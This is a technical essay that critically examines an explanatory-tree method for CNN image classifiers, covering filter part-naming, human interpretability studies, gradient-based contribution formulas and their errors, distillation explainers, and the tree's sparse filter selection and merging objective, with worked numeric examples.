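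A bell curve has no edge, so the size of the region depends on where the researcher cuts it off. Luo and colleagues count a pixel as inside if its influence exceeds roughly 5% of the centre's. A filter centred on a bird's neck usually also responds to the head and breast, and a different cut-off can change which part seems to fit the filter best.

### What people called the regions

Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label each filter. A worker looked at the 60 image regions that activated the filter most, described their common theme in their own words and marked any that did not fit. The worker also assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which the worker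 had to reject.

A filter's precision was the share of its best example images that fitted the worker's theme. Around 60% of the filters in each layer had a precision above 75%. In pool5 of Places-CNN, 115 of the 256 filters did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete, or that these filters represent textures or parts.

They also question whether the parts that matter for recognition are the ones that have names. People have words for the functional parts of a face, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, but a network might do just as well by dividing the face differently. The workers could handle filters that didn't match a named part by writing "blue" or "vertical lines", or by rejecting images, but the tree's naming procedure accepts only the names of object parts.

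### The filter-to-part matrix

Zhang and colleagues record the names in a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ that has one row for each part and one column for each filter. An entry is 1 if the filter has that part's name and 0 if it does not, and each column contains a single 1. If $\boldsymbol{\rho}_i$ lists the filters' contributions to the score for image $i$, the parts' contributions are

$$\boldsymbol{\varrho}_i = \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\rho}_i$$

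Each row therefore adds up the contributions of all the filters that share a name.

The researchers filled in the matrix differently for each dataset. For the 30 ImageNet animals, they chose each filter's part by hand. For VOC Part, which outlines dozens of small parts, they used a handful of merged parts and assigned each filter the one closest to its region across all images of the animal. For the birds of CUB200-2011, they assigned each filter the nearest of four marked points: the breast, forehead, nape and tail.

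Four points are too few for a bird. Suppose that a network has five filters, which respond to the beak, crown, nape, wing and tail, and that they contribute 2, 1, 1, 3 and 1 to the score. The beak and crown are nearest to the forehead, and the folded wing is nearest to the breast. With the rows in the order breast, forehead, nape, tail, the calculation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\1\\3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

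A reader would conclude that the breast contributed three eighths of the total, although no filter responds to the breast.

The example is invented, but such filters exist. When Zhang and colleagues named filters by hand in a network trained on VOC Part's birds, 11.5% responded to wings and 5.8% to feet. If the filters trained on CUB200-2011 are similar, about one in six responds to a wing or a foot but gets the name of another part. In the standard example of a decision mode, wing filters matter most for a flying bird, but in a tree for CUB200-2011 those filters could not be called wing filters.

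The matrix also has no row for filters that match no part. A filter that responds to the grass under a cow would probably be labeled "leg". Cropping the photographs to a single animal makes such filters less likely, but some background remains. In the hand-named VOC networks, the shares for each animal add up to 100%, so every filter counted there received a part name. Those shares are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the researchers named about a tenth of the layer's 512 filters.

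Filters that respond to a junction between parts, such as where the torso meets the tail, cause a similar problem. Each column contains a single 1, so such a filter's whole contribution goes to one of the two parts. Fractional entries could split the contribution between them, and an extra row for unnamed filters would keep doubtful contributions separate. Readers could use the total contribution in that row to see how much of the score the part names cover.

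The choice of part names affects the result even when every name is correct. In the hand labels, the head is a single part for birds and horses, but for cats it is divided into eyes, nose and mouth, and ears. About 90% of the cat network's named filters respond to parts of the head, but none is called "head". Even if the cat and bird networks depended on the head equally, a chart of part contributions might show several moderate ones for the cat and a single large one for the bird.

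A correct name describes only what makes the filter respond. A tail filter may respond strongly to a photograph but, depending on its weight, barely affect the score for "bird" or even lower it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their heat maps of filter responses do not show contributions, because they leave out the weights. The discrepancy maps do not show contributions either.

### Whether people can tell what a filter detects

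Naming filters by hand assumes that a person can tell what excites a filter by looking at examples. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that strongly excited a filter, usually beside others that hardly excited it, and then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. With photographs as examples, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly exciting photograph instead of nine, and no weakly exciting ones, accuracy fell to 73%.

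People can match photographs without knowing which part of them matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph and covered a different 90 × 90 square in each. Participants had to choose the copy that would excite the filter more. Someone who knows that a filter detects dogs' heads should expect covering the head to reduce the response more than covering the paws. Participants scored 60% without examples and 66–68% with them. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%. The squares were too large to isolate small features, which made the task harder, but the result suggests that people often recognise a theme without knowing which part of the image causes the response.

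How well people can interpret a unit also depends on the test photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine networks with the photographs that excited each unit most and least, and participants answered correctly about 80% of the time. For two of the networks, the researchers then drew the test photographs from the 99th percentile of responses instead. Accuracy fell sharply, and the units that had been easiest did not reliably stay easy. A part name based on a filter's strongest responses may therefore not fit its moderate ones, which is a problem because a tree of contributions uses the filter's response in every training image of the category.

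Even the good scores were somewhat inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have fallen to 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a residual network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still eliminate the photograph that resembled the weakly exciting examples. The 2023 study had rated ResNet-50 as slightly easier to understand, but the transformer does better when scores are measured against these baselines.

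### Synthetic images as a guide to a filter

Several of these studies also tested feature visualisation, which creates an image to activate a chosen filter. The procedure usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the filter's response. Its supporters hoped it would isolate what causes the response. In photographs, a dog's eye nearly always appears with a dog's face, so examples alone may not show which of the two triggers the filter.

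In practice, photographs worked better than synthetic images. In the tests by Borowski and colleagues, participants scored 92% with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and they were slower and less confident with the synthetic images. In the covered-square task, synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs. On the harder test photographs in the 2023 study, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance.

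The images themselves are also open to doubt. Unconstrained results look like noise, so researchers add rules that favour smoother, more natural pictures, and these rules influence what appears. A synthetic image also shows only the extreme of a filter's behaviour and can miss patterns that produce, for example, 70% of the maximum response. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Robert Geirhos and others that feature visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead.

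*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) improved the technique with a method called MACO and tested it on 191 people using pairs of partly covered images. The test used output-layer units, each of which represents a whole category, so it does not show whether MACO helps people recognise parts. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) chose photographs over synthetic images because synthetic images consistently scored lower with people. By 2026, Colin and colleagues were showing participants a MACO image together with nine photographs and their heat maps.

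The tree method largely avoids this dispute because its part names come from regions of real photographs.

### Measuring clarity without people, and with better tasks

Tests with people are too expensive to run on every filter in a network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares each test photograph with the examples by visual similarity. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in people's answers allows. The researchers applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The program also compares photographs with the weakly exciting examples, so it can probably benefit from elimination as people do.

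*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separately measures how clear a unit's examples are and how many concepts they mix. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually score as less interpretable on these measures, which is hard to reconcile with the trend across the 835 networks. The two approaches measure different things, and neither settles which networks have filters that people can name.

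Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two tasks closer to naming a part. In one, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders, instead of single units, across six vision transformers. On a scale where chance is 50, median click scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which was trained without labels, to 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer.

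DINOv2 also received the highest confidence ratings, although its features had the lowest click scores and the least agreement between descriptions. A person can therefore be sure of a name that others would not choose. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison between independent labellers for the hand-named filters of the ImageNet animals. Collecting a second set of names would be an easy way to find the doubtful ones.

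The strongest predictor of clear features in the 2026 study was locality, the degree to which responses concentrate in a small area. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores, though across only six models. The filter loss is designed to concentrate responses, so there is some reason to expect the loss to make filters easier to name. However, in a 2023 study of individual units, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between a sharply localised peak and people's success. Neither study included networks trained with the filter loss.

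## Writing one image's score as a sum of filter contributions

A filter's effect on the score for "bird" depends on the fully connected layers, which combine the responses of all the filters, so the filter's part name does not show how large that effect is. Zhang and colleagues measure it by rewriting those layers, for one photograph at a time, as a weighted sum of the responses in the top feature maps.

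### A linear formula for one photograph

A fully connected layer only multiplies and adds, so a stack of such layers without ReLUs would amount to a single weighted sum. With ReLUs between the layers, the stack is still a weighted sum for any one photograph, because each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, which is the same as multiplying by 1 or 0. The weights depend on which ReLUs are active for that photograph.

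Suppose that a very small network has a head filter and a torso filter, with one response each, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Two hidden units and an output follow:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 3h_2 + 0.5$$

For a photograph with responses (2, 1), only $h_1$ is active, so the score is $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5 = 4.5$. For a photograph with responses (1, 2), both units are active, and the score is $-x_1 + 5x_2 - 1.5 = 7.5$. The head has a weight of 2 in the first photograph and −1 in the second, although the network is the same. The score is a piecewise linear function, meaning that it consists of linear pieces that meet where a ReLU switches on or off.

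For a real network, the same formula runs over every row $h$, column $w$ and filter $d$ of the top feature maps:

$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)}\,x^{(h,w,d)} + b, \qquad g = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

A backward pass through the network gives the gradients $g$, and subtracting the sum of the weighted responses from the score gives the constant $b$. Zhang and colleagues treat the weights $g$ as the photograph's rationale and each product of weight and response as a contribution. The formula gives the photograph's exact score and still holds if the responses change slightly, as long as no ReLU switches on or off.

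### From a grid of weights to one number per filter

On the 14 × 14 maps of VGG-16, with 512 filters, a rationale of this kind has 100,352 weights. Zhang and colleagues reduce it to 512 by collapsing each filter's grid of responses, and its grid of gradients, to single numbers:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(d)} = \frac{X_d}{s_d}, \qquad \mathbf{g}^{(d)} = s_d\,\bar g_d$$

Here $X_d$ is the sum of filter $d$'s responses across its map, $\bar g_d$ is the average of its gradients over the same positions, and $s_d$ is the filter's average response over all images and positions. The score is then approximately $\mathbf{g}^{T}\mathbf{x} + b$.

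Multiplying the two numbers cancels $s_d$, so the filter's contribution is its total response times its average gradient. But $s_d$ does affect how the weights of different filters compare. A filter that typically responds with 10 and has an average gradient of 0.1 gets the same weight as one that typically responds with 1 and has an average gradient of 1. The collapsed rationale therefore shows how much each filter affects the score at its usual response strength.

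Zhang and colleagues justify the collapse by pointing out that each retrained filter has a single peak. But a single peak isn't enough to make the approximation exact. Take a 2 × 2 map with one response:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The exact contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. The average gradient is 0.2, so the collapsed contribution is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the gradients in the three empty cells were −0.3, the average would be −0.1 and the collapsed contribution would be −0.4, so a filter that counted in favour of the category would appear to count against it.

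In general, the collapse introduces an error of

$$\sum_{h,w} x^{(h,w,d)}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x^{(h,w,d)}} - \bar g_d\right)$$

The error is zero if the gradient is the same at every position. If there is only one response, the error is zero only if the gradient at that position equals the average. Masking does not help, because at most 25 cells of a masked 14 × 14 map contain a response, so at least 171 of the 196 gradients in the average belong to cells that added nothing to the sum. Using the gradient at the peak would give the correct 2.0 in the example, but the average probably suits a tree better, because the weight then depends less on where the head is in the photograph.

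Grad-CAM averages gradients in the same way, and *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) examines how this affects heat maps. Averaging is harmless in a network that reduces each feature map to its mean before one fully connected layer, because all positions in a map have the same gradient. In a network that feeds the maps directly into one fully connected layer, each position has its own weight, so averaging can highlight places that did not raise the score. HiResCAM instead multiplies each response by its own gradient. Summing these products over one filter's grid would give the filter's contribution without averaging the gradients.

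Draelos and Carin measured the distance between each heat map and the terms the network had added up. On one network, Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes, while HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction. These figures concern locations, so they do not show how wrong the totals per filter would be. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method on networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as AlexNet and the VGG networks. The cause of the error remains in these networks because the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position.

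### What the constant leaves out

The constant $b$ can be larger than the score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) showed that it comes from the network's biases, the learned constants that units normally add to their weighted sums. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradients times the inputs add up to the output exactly. With biases, the remainder $b$ is the sum of every bias times the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. In the small network above, the bias of −1 in $h_1$ has a gradient of 2 and the output's own bias is 0.5, so $b = (-1)(2) + 0.5 = -1.5$.

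In an explanatory tree, $b$ therefore combines the thresholds of all the active units in the fully connected layers. These thresholds do not belong to any single filter, so the formula does not include them in any part's contribution.

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, points out that the same score can be broken down at any layer, with different results. For example, a network could compute $y = x$ as $10 - \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - x)$. If $x$ is 3, the input contributes 3 and the constant is 0. One layer later, the hidden unit has a response of 7 and a weight of −1, so it contributes −7 and the constant is 10. Both accounts are correct, but a reader who saw only the −7 would think the evidence was against the category.

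Real networks behave similarly. ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a gazelle a score of 18.3, yet in many of its layers the contributions added up to a negative number. Grabska-Barwińska also set all the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet networks. Most of the modern ones stopped working, and every network that was sensitive to the change used batch normalisation, a technique that rescales responses during training. AlexNet and VGG-16 lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

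That is encouraging for the tree, which uses AlexNet and VGG networks. However, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with newly initialised ones, trained them on a different task, and do not report how large $b$ became. Accuracy can also stay the same while every score shifts. In Grabska-Barwińska's tests, removing the biases did not improve the best heat maps from ResNet-50. But a heat map depends only on relative brightness, while a claim that the head supplied 20% of a score depends on the total.

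The tree's pie charts leave out the constant $b$. For each part, Zhang and colleagues divide the absolute value of its contribution by the sum of the absolute values for all parts. Suppose the head contributes 3, the feet −1 and the constant 4, for a score of 6. The chart would show 75% for the head and 25% for the feet, although the feet lowered the score and the constant supplied two thirds of it.

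### Scaling the rationale to unit length

To prepare the rationales for comparison, Zhang and colleagues also divide $\mathbf{g}$ by its length, $\|\mathbf{g}\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They divide $y$ and $b$ by the same number to keep the equation balanced.

Suppose two photographs both have collapsed responses of (1, 1), but one has the rationale (3, 4) and the other (0.3, 0.4). Dividing each rationale by its length, 5 or 0.5, gives (0.6, 0.8) for both. The head still contributes three quarters as much as the torso in each photograph, but the division has removed the tenfold difference in the head's contribution between the two photographs.

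The scores change too, and their order can reverse. If the original scores are 10 and 4 and the lengths of the rationales are 5 and 1, the scaled scores are 2 and 4. Zhang and colleagues say that the scaling involves no loss of generality, which is true of the proportions within a photograph. Comparing absolute amounts between photographs would require multiplying each contribution by the original length of its rationale.

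### Contribution by gradient and by deletion

Many readers will take "the head contributed 0.8" to mean that the score would fall by 0.8 without the head. The gradient formula does not guarantee this, even before any collapsing or scaling. Consider a unit that responds only if the head and torso are both fairly strong:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

With both responses at 0.8, the score is 0.6. Both gradients are 1, so each part contributes 0.8 and $b$ is −1. Deleting the head by setting $x_1$ to zero switches the unit off and lowers the score to 0. This drop of 0.6 is smaller than the head's contribution of 0.8. Deleting the torso instead has the same effect.

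The opposite case is a score that either part can push to its maximum:

$$y = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1)$$

A ReLU network can compute this as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a version with one input. If both responses are 1, the score is 1. Slightly changing either response doesn't change the score, so both gradients and both contributions are zero, and the formula assigns the whole score to $b$. But the parts did matter, because deleting both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

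The two definitions agree when deleting a part doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. If both responses in the first unit were 3, the score would be 5, and deleting either part would lower it by 3, which is that part's gradient contribution. In a real network, deleting a whole part sets many responses to zero at once and can switch many ReLUs, so the two definitions may well disagree. This matters because Zhang and colleagues use deletion as their benchmark for the tree's part contributions.

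Deletion can overcount or undercount the parts' contributions. In the unit that needs both parts, the two drops add up to 1.2, twice the score, because each deletion removes the same joint effect. When either part is enough, deleting one changes nothing, so both parts get zero. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), Deng, Zou and colleagues object to deletion mainly because of this repeated counting. They object to multiplying gradients by inputs because a linear approximation ignores interactions.

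Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the joint effect between the parts instead. The Shapley method starts with both parts deleted, adds them one at a time in every order, and averages the increase from adding each part. In the unit that needs both parts, adding the first part doesn't change the output and adding the second raises it by 0.6, so each part averages 0.3 over the two orders. Integrated gradients raises both responses together from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient for each response along the way, and multiplies that average by the response's actual value. In the same unit, the gradient is 0 for the first 62.5% of the way and 1 for the rest, so it averages 0.375 and each part gets 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3.

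| Contribution of each part | Both parts needed (score 0.6) | Either part enough (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times response | 0.8 | 0 |
| Drop after deleting that part | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Only the last two definitions give contributions that add up to the score in both cases, and they do so by using responses that the photograph did not produce. The gradient is better for questions such as what happens if the head response rises slightly, and it is correctly zero when the score is already at its maximum.

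Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, in general, a list with one number per input cannot both depend only on the linear piece that applies to a photograph and contain enough information to recover the score. A linear formula for $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, which is one more number than the list has. A rationale together with $b$ has enough numbers, but a pie chart of the parts does not.

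### Training a second network to find the weights

Another way to get part contributions is to train a separate model to supply the weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, call the network under study the performer and the new model the explainer. The explainer approximates the performer's score $\hat y$ as

$$\hat y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(I)\,y_i + b$$

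where $y_i$ is the strength of visual concept $i$ in image $I$, and $\alpha_i(I)$ is a weight that the explainer chooses for that image. For object parts, the concepts are the filters of a network trained with the filter loss. The explainer is itself a 152-layer residual network, which takes the performer's top feature maps as input and returns one weight per filter. Its training needs no labels, only the performer's scores, and it reduces the squared difference between those scores and the weighted sum. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of imitation distillation.

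In one example, the explainer attributes 47.4% of a bird's score to the torso, 17.8% to the head and 7.1% to the wing. Another 25.2% goes to the joints between head and torso and between body and tail.

The explainer does not change the performer's weights, so it does not reduce the performer's accuracy. This advantage is limited for object parts, because the performer has already been retrained with the filter loss. A second experiment avoids this retraining. It uses a VGG-16 network that recognises 40 facial attributes, and explains the network's score for "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" or "young" in terms of the other 39. For instance, a low score for "goatee" can raise the score for "attractive".

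#### Too many ways to reach the same score

The design has a serious problem, which Chen and colleagues call biased interpretation. Suppose the score is 6 and the head and torso filters both respond with 2. Weights of 3 and 0 reproduce the score, but so do 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5. With hundreds of filters and only one score to match per image, the training objective does not favor the weights that reflect what the performer does. In practice, explainers trained this way relied on a few filters and left out most of the strongly active ones.

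Chen and colleagues counter this with a prior loss, an extra penalty for weights whose proportions differ from those of a rough estimate. For filters, the estimate is the average gradient, as in the tree, with negative values set to zero. For facial attributes, they estimate each weight by slightly changing a layer that all the attributes share, in the direction that raises one attribute's score, and dividing the change in the target score by the change in that attribute's score.

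The penalty weakens during training. Its strength in epoch $t$, the $t$-th pass through the training images, is $\beta/\sqrt{t}$, so with $\beta = 10$ it falls from 10 in the first epoch to 1 in the hundredth. The gradients thus guide the explainer at the start, and matching the score matters more later. For object parts, the design also forces all the weights to be positive, on the reasoning that detecting a part should support detecting the animal. The explainer therefore cannot show that a filter lowered the score, even if it did.

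#### What the prior loss changed

To check the part contributions, Chen and colleagues deleted each part's filters from a dog network, recorded how much the score dropped, and rescaled the drops to add up to the score. For the unit that needs both parts, this rescaling would turn the two drops of 0.6 into 0.3 each, the same as the Shapley values. If either part alone were enough, both drops would be zero and the rescaling would require dividing by zero.

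Errors are fractions of the average score:

| | Eye | Mouth and nose | Ear | Torso | Leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior loss | 0.399 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| Prior loss, β = 10 | 0.202 | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| Prior loss, β = 25 | 0.181 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.089 |

The stronger prior nearly halves the average error. The eye's contribution is still off by 18% of a typical score, and the weaker prior slightly increases the error for the torso and leg.

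A preprint with the same title, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), reports how evenly the contributions were spread over the filters. For VGG-16, adding the prior loss raised the entropy of the distribution from 4.392 to 5.932. If the logarithms are natural, these values correspond to even spreads over about 81 and 377 of the 512 filters. However, the prior loss pulls the weights towards the gradients, so a wider spread does not show that the new contributions are correct. The 2019 version also measures how much information about the true contributions the explanation loses, but it calculates the "true" contributions from the same gradient estimates, so the measure inevitably favours an explainer trained to match them.

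An explainer can predict the performer's score well and still divide it badly among the parts. In the preprint, the biased VGG-16 explainers, trained without the prior loss, missed the score by an average of 3.6% of its range, compared with 4.1% for those trained with it. The biased explainers also classified the images more accurately (96.7%) than those trained with the prior loss (95.6%) and the performer itself (95.4%).

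For faces, the explainers averaged 87.4% accuracy and the performer 90.2%. The largest drop was for "attractive", from 81.5% to 76.8%. Chen and colleagues treat such gaps as a measure of what the chosen concepts do not capture. This is a useful check that a tree's pie charts do not provide.

### Whether gradients are more direct than distillation

Zhang and colleagues argue that their tree reflects a network's predictions "more directly and strictly" than distillation does, because its weights come from the network's own gradients. The argument is sound for the full formula, which has one weight per response. The network's parameters and the photograph determine the gradients, so there is no second model that could learn convenient but wrong weights. Chen and colleagues' work on the additive explainer supports this, since they had to use gradients to make its contributions plausible.

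The case is weaker for the tree as built. Collapsing the grids replaces an exact formula with an approximation, and Zhang and colleagues do not measure its error separately. In the tree's upper nodes, they also fit the constant and the choice of filters to the network's scores, which resembles distillation. Even an exact gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it may wrongly predict the effect of removing a part.

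The same research group has voiced this last doubt; Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of both papers. In an appendix to their preprint, Chen and colleagues call the tree's assumption that a feature's importance is proportional to its gradient "quite problematic". They consider it acceptable for the tree because the tree describes groups of images, so errors in single images should matter less. The experiments do not settle the issue, because they compare explainers with and without the prior loss but do not test the plain gradients themselves as an explanation.

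Grouping helps only with errors that differ from image to image. If the collapse overstates the head's contribution in some photographs and understates it in others, an average over many photographs will be more accurate. But if the head and the torso are each enough to bring the score to its maximum in every photograph of a group, all the gradients are zero, and so is their average.

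## Clustering rationales into a tree with sparse filter weights

A category with 1,000 training images has 1,000 rationales, too many to read and each with its own errors. In their work on explanatory graphs, Zhang and colleagues say the tree summarises the "inaccurate rationale" of each prediction. The tree replaces many of these rationales with a few shared ones by repeatedly merging two groups of images. Each group's decision mode also includes a constant.

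Each category has its own tree. Images of that category are positive, and all others are negative. Only positive images become leaves. The algorithm uses negative images only to decide which groups to merge.

### From single images to groups

The algorithm starts with a flat tree, in which the root has one child for each positive image. Each child holds that image's rationale, which includes every filter.

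At each step, the algorithm picks two children of the root and inserts a new node between them and the root. The new node covers the images of both. The old nodes keep their weights but are not merged again, so the root has one fewer child after every step.

The new node needs weights of its own. The algorithm first looks for a common direction, the unit vector $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ with the highest total cosine similarity to the rationales of the node's images $\Omega_v$:

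$$\max_{\bar{\mathbf{g}}} \sum_{i \in \Omega_v} \mathrm{cosine}(\mathbf{g}_i, \bar{\mathbf{g}}), \qquad \|\bar{\mathbf{g}}\| = 1$$

All the rationales have length 1, so this total is the dot product of $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ with their sum. The total is highest when $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ points the same way as the sum, so the solution is the sum divided by its length. Every image counts equally, regardless of when it joined the group.

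Suppose that a network has one filter each for the head, torso and feet, and that three photographs of birds have these rationales:

$$\mathbf{g}_1 = (0.8,\, 0.6,\, 0), \qquad \mathbf{g}_2 = (0.6,\, 0.8,\, 0), \qquad \mathbf{g}_3 = (0,\, 0.6,\, 0.8)$$

The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while the third has similarities of 0.36 and 0.48 with them. Merging the first two gives the sum (1.4, 1.4, 0) and the common direction (0.71, 0.71, 0).

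If the filters' responses to image 1 are (2, 1, 1), the head contributes 1.6 and the torso 0.6 at the leaf, so the head's share is 73%. At the merged node, the same responses give contributions of 1.41 and 0.71. The head's share falls to 67% because the merged weights also reflect image 2, whose score is more sensitive to the torso.

### Which filters a group keeps

In VGG-16, the common direction still has 512 weights. The next step, sparse selection, decides which of them to keep. A vector $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ has a 1 for every filter that stays and a 0 for every filter that goes, and the node's final weights are $\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\alpha} \circ \bar{\mathbf{g}}$, where the circle means multiplying entry by entry. The node then estimates the score of image $i$ as $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}_i + b$. The algorithm chooses $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and the constant $b$ together:

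$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha},\, b}\; \frac{1}{|\Omega_v|}\sum_{i \in \Omega_v} \left(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}_i + b - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_d \alpha_d$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the estimates, and the second adds $\lambda$ for each filter kept. A filter is worth keeping only if it lowers the error by more than $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-6}$ times the square root of the number of images in the node. This makes $\lambda$ $10^{-5}$ for 100 images and $10^{-4}$ for 10,000, so a filter must lower the error more to be kept in a larger node. With 512 filters there are $2^{512}$ possible selections, too many to try one by one. Zhang and colleagues mention sparse representation but don't name a solver.

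The remaining filters keep their weights from $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$, so only the constant can adjust to make up for the dropped ones. As a result, dropping a filter can leave the estimates unchanged. Suppose the responses to image 2 are (1, 1, 1) and both images have a constant of zero, so their scores are 2.2 and 1.4. With every filter included, the merged node's best constant is 0.03, and its estimates are 2.15 and 1.45. Dropping the torso filter lowers both weighted sums by 0.71, but raising the constant by the same amount, to 0.74, restores both estimates.

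The error is therefore the same with or without the torso, and the charge per filter makes the shorter list better. The feet filter also goes, because its weight is zero. The head filter has to stay, because without it the node would estimate 1.8 for both images. The three explanations of image 1 look like this:

| | Head | Torso | Constant | Estimated score | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
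| Leaf | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 73% |
| Merged node, all filters | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 2.15 | 67% |
| Merged node after sparse selection | 1.41 | dropped | 0.74 | 2.15 | 100% |

In general, if the shared weights fit a group perfectly, dropping one filter adds an error equal to the variance of its contributions across the group. Dropping a filter that adds the same large amount to every bird's score therefore adds no error, while a filter with small but uneven contributions may be worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues write that general modes usually select "significant object parts" and ignore the rest, but the formula favors filters whose contributions vary within the group, and a part can be important to every image without its contribution varying much. The pie charts of part contributions leave out the constant, so they would not show that the torso's 0.71 had moved there.

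Real contributions are seldom exactly constant, and the problem is minor if the selection drops only a few weak filters. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many filters any node keeps. We cannot infer that number from the seemingly tiny value of $\lambda$, because its effect depends on the size of the scaled scores, which they also do not report.

### What a merge has to achieve

So far, the merge of images 1 and 2 has been an assumption. The algorithm decides whether to merge them using an objective that weighs how well the tree separates positive from negative images against how many children the root has.

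For each training image $i$, the tree's estimate $\hat h_i$ comes from the best-matching child of the root. A softmax over all the training images, $\Omega$, turns these estimates into likelihoods:

$$P(\mathbf{x}_i) = \frac{\exp(\gamma \hat h_i)}{\sum_{j \in \Omega} \exp(\gamma \hat h_j)}$$

The constant $\gamma$ is 1 divided by the average score of the positive images, so a typical positive image has a value of about 1 for $\gamma\hat h$. Zhang and colleagues call $P(\mathbf{x}_i)$ the likelihood that image $i$ is positive, although the values add up to 1 over all images and so measure each image's standing relative to the others. The objective to maximise is

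$$E = e^{-\beta |V|} \prod_{i \in \Omega^+} \frac{P(\mathbf{x}_i)}{Q(\mathbf{x}_i)}$$

where $\Omega^+$ is the set of positive images, $Q$ gives the likelihoods under the initial flat tree, and $|V|$ is the number of children of the root. $Q$ never changes, so it does not affect which merge is best. Each merge reduces $|V|$ by one, so the change in the logarithm of $E$ at step $t$ is

$$\Delta \log E = \beta + \sum_{i \in \Omega^+} \big[\log P_t(\mathbf{x}_i) - \log P_{t-1}(\mathbf{x}_i)\big]$$

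With $\beta = 1$, the value used in all the experiments, a merge improves the objective only if the total log-likelihood of all the category's positive images falls by less than 1. With 1,000 positive images, that is an average fall of less than 0.001 per image.

Suppose the training set has only two photographs of birds and one of gravel, and $\gamma\hat h$ is 1.2 and 0.8 for the birds and −1 for the gravel. The log-likelihoods of the birds add up to −1.55. If merging the birds changes the estimates to 1.0, 1.0 and −0.6, the total falls by about 0.02 to −1.58, so $\Delta \log E$ is 0.98 and the merge is worthwhile. If the merged node instead gave the gravel a value of 2, higher than either bird's, the total would fall by 1.55 and the algorithm would reject the merge.

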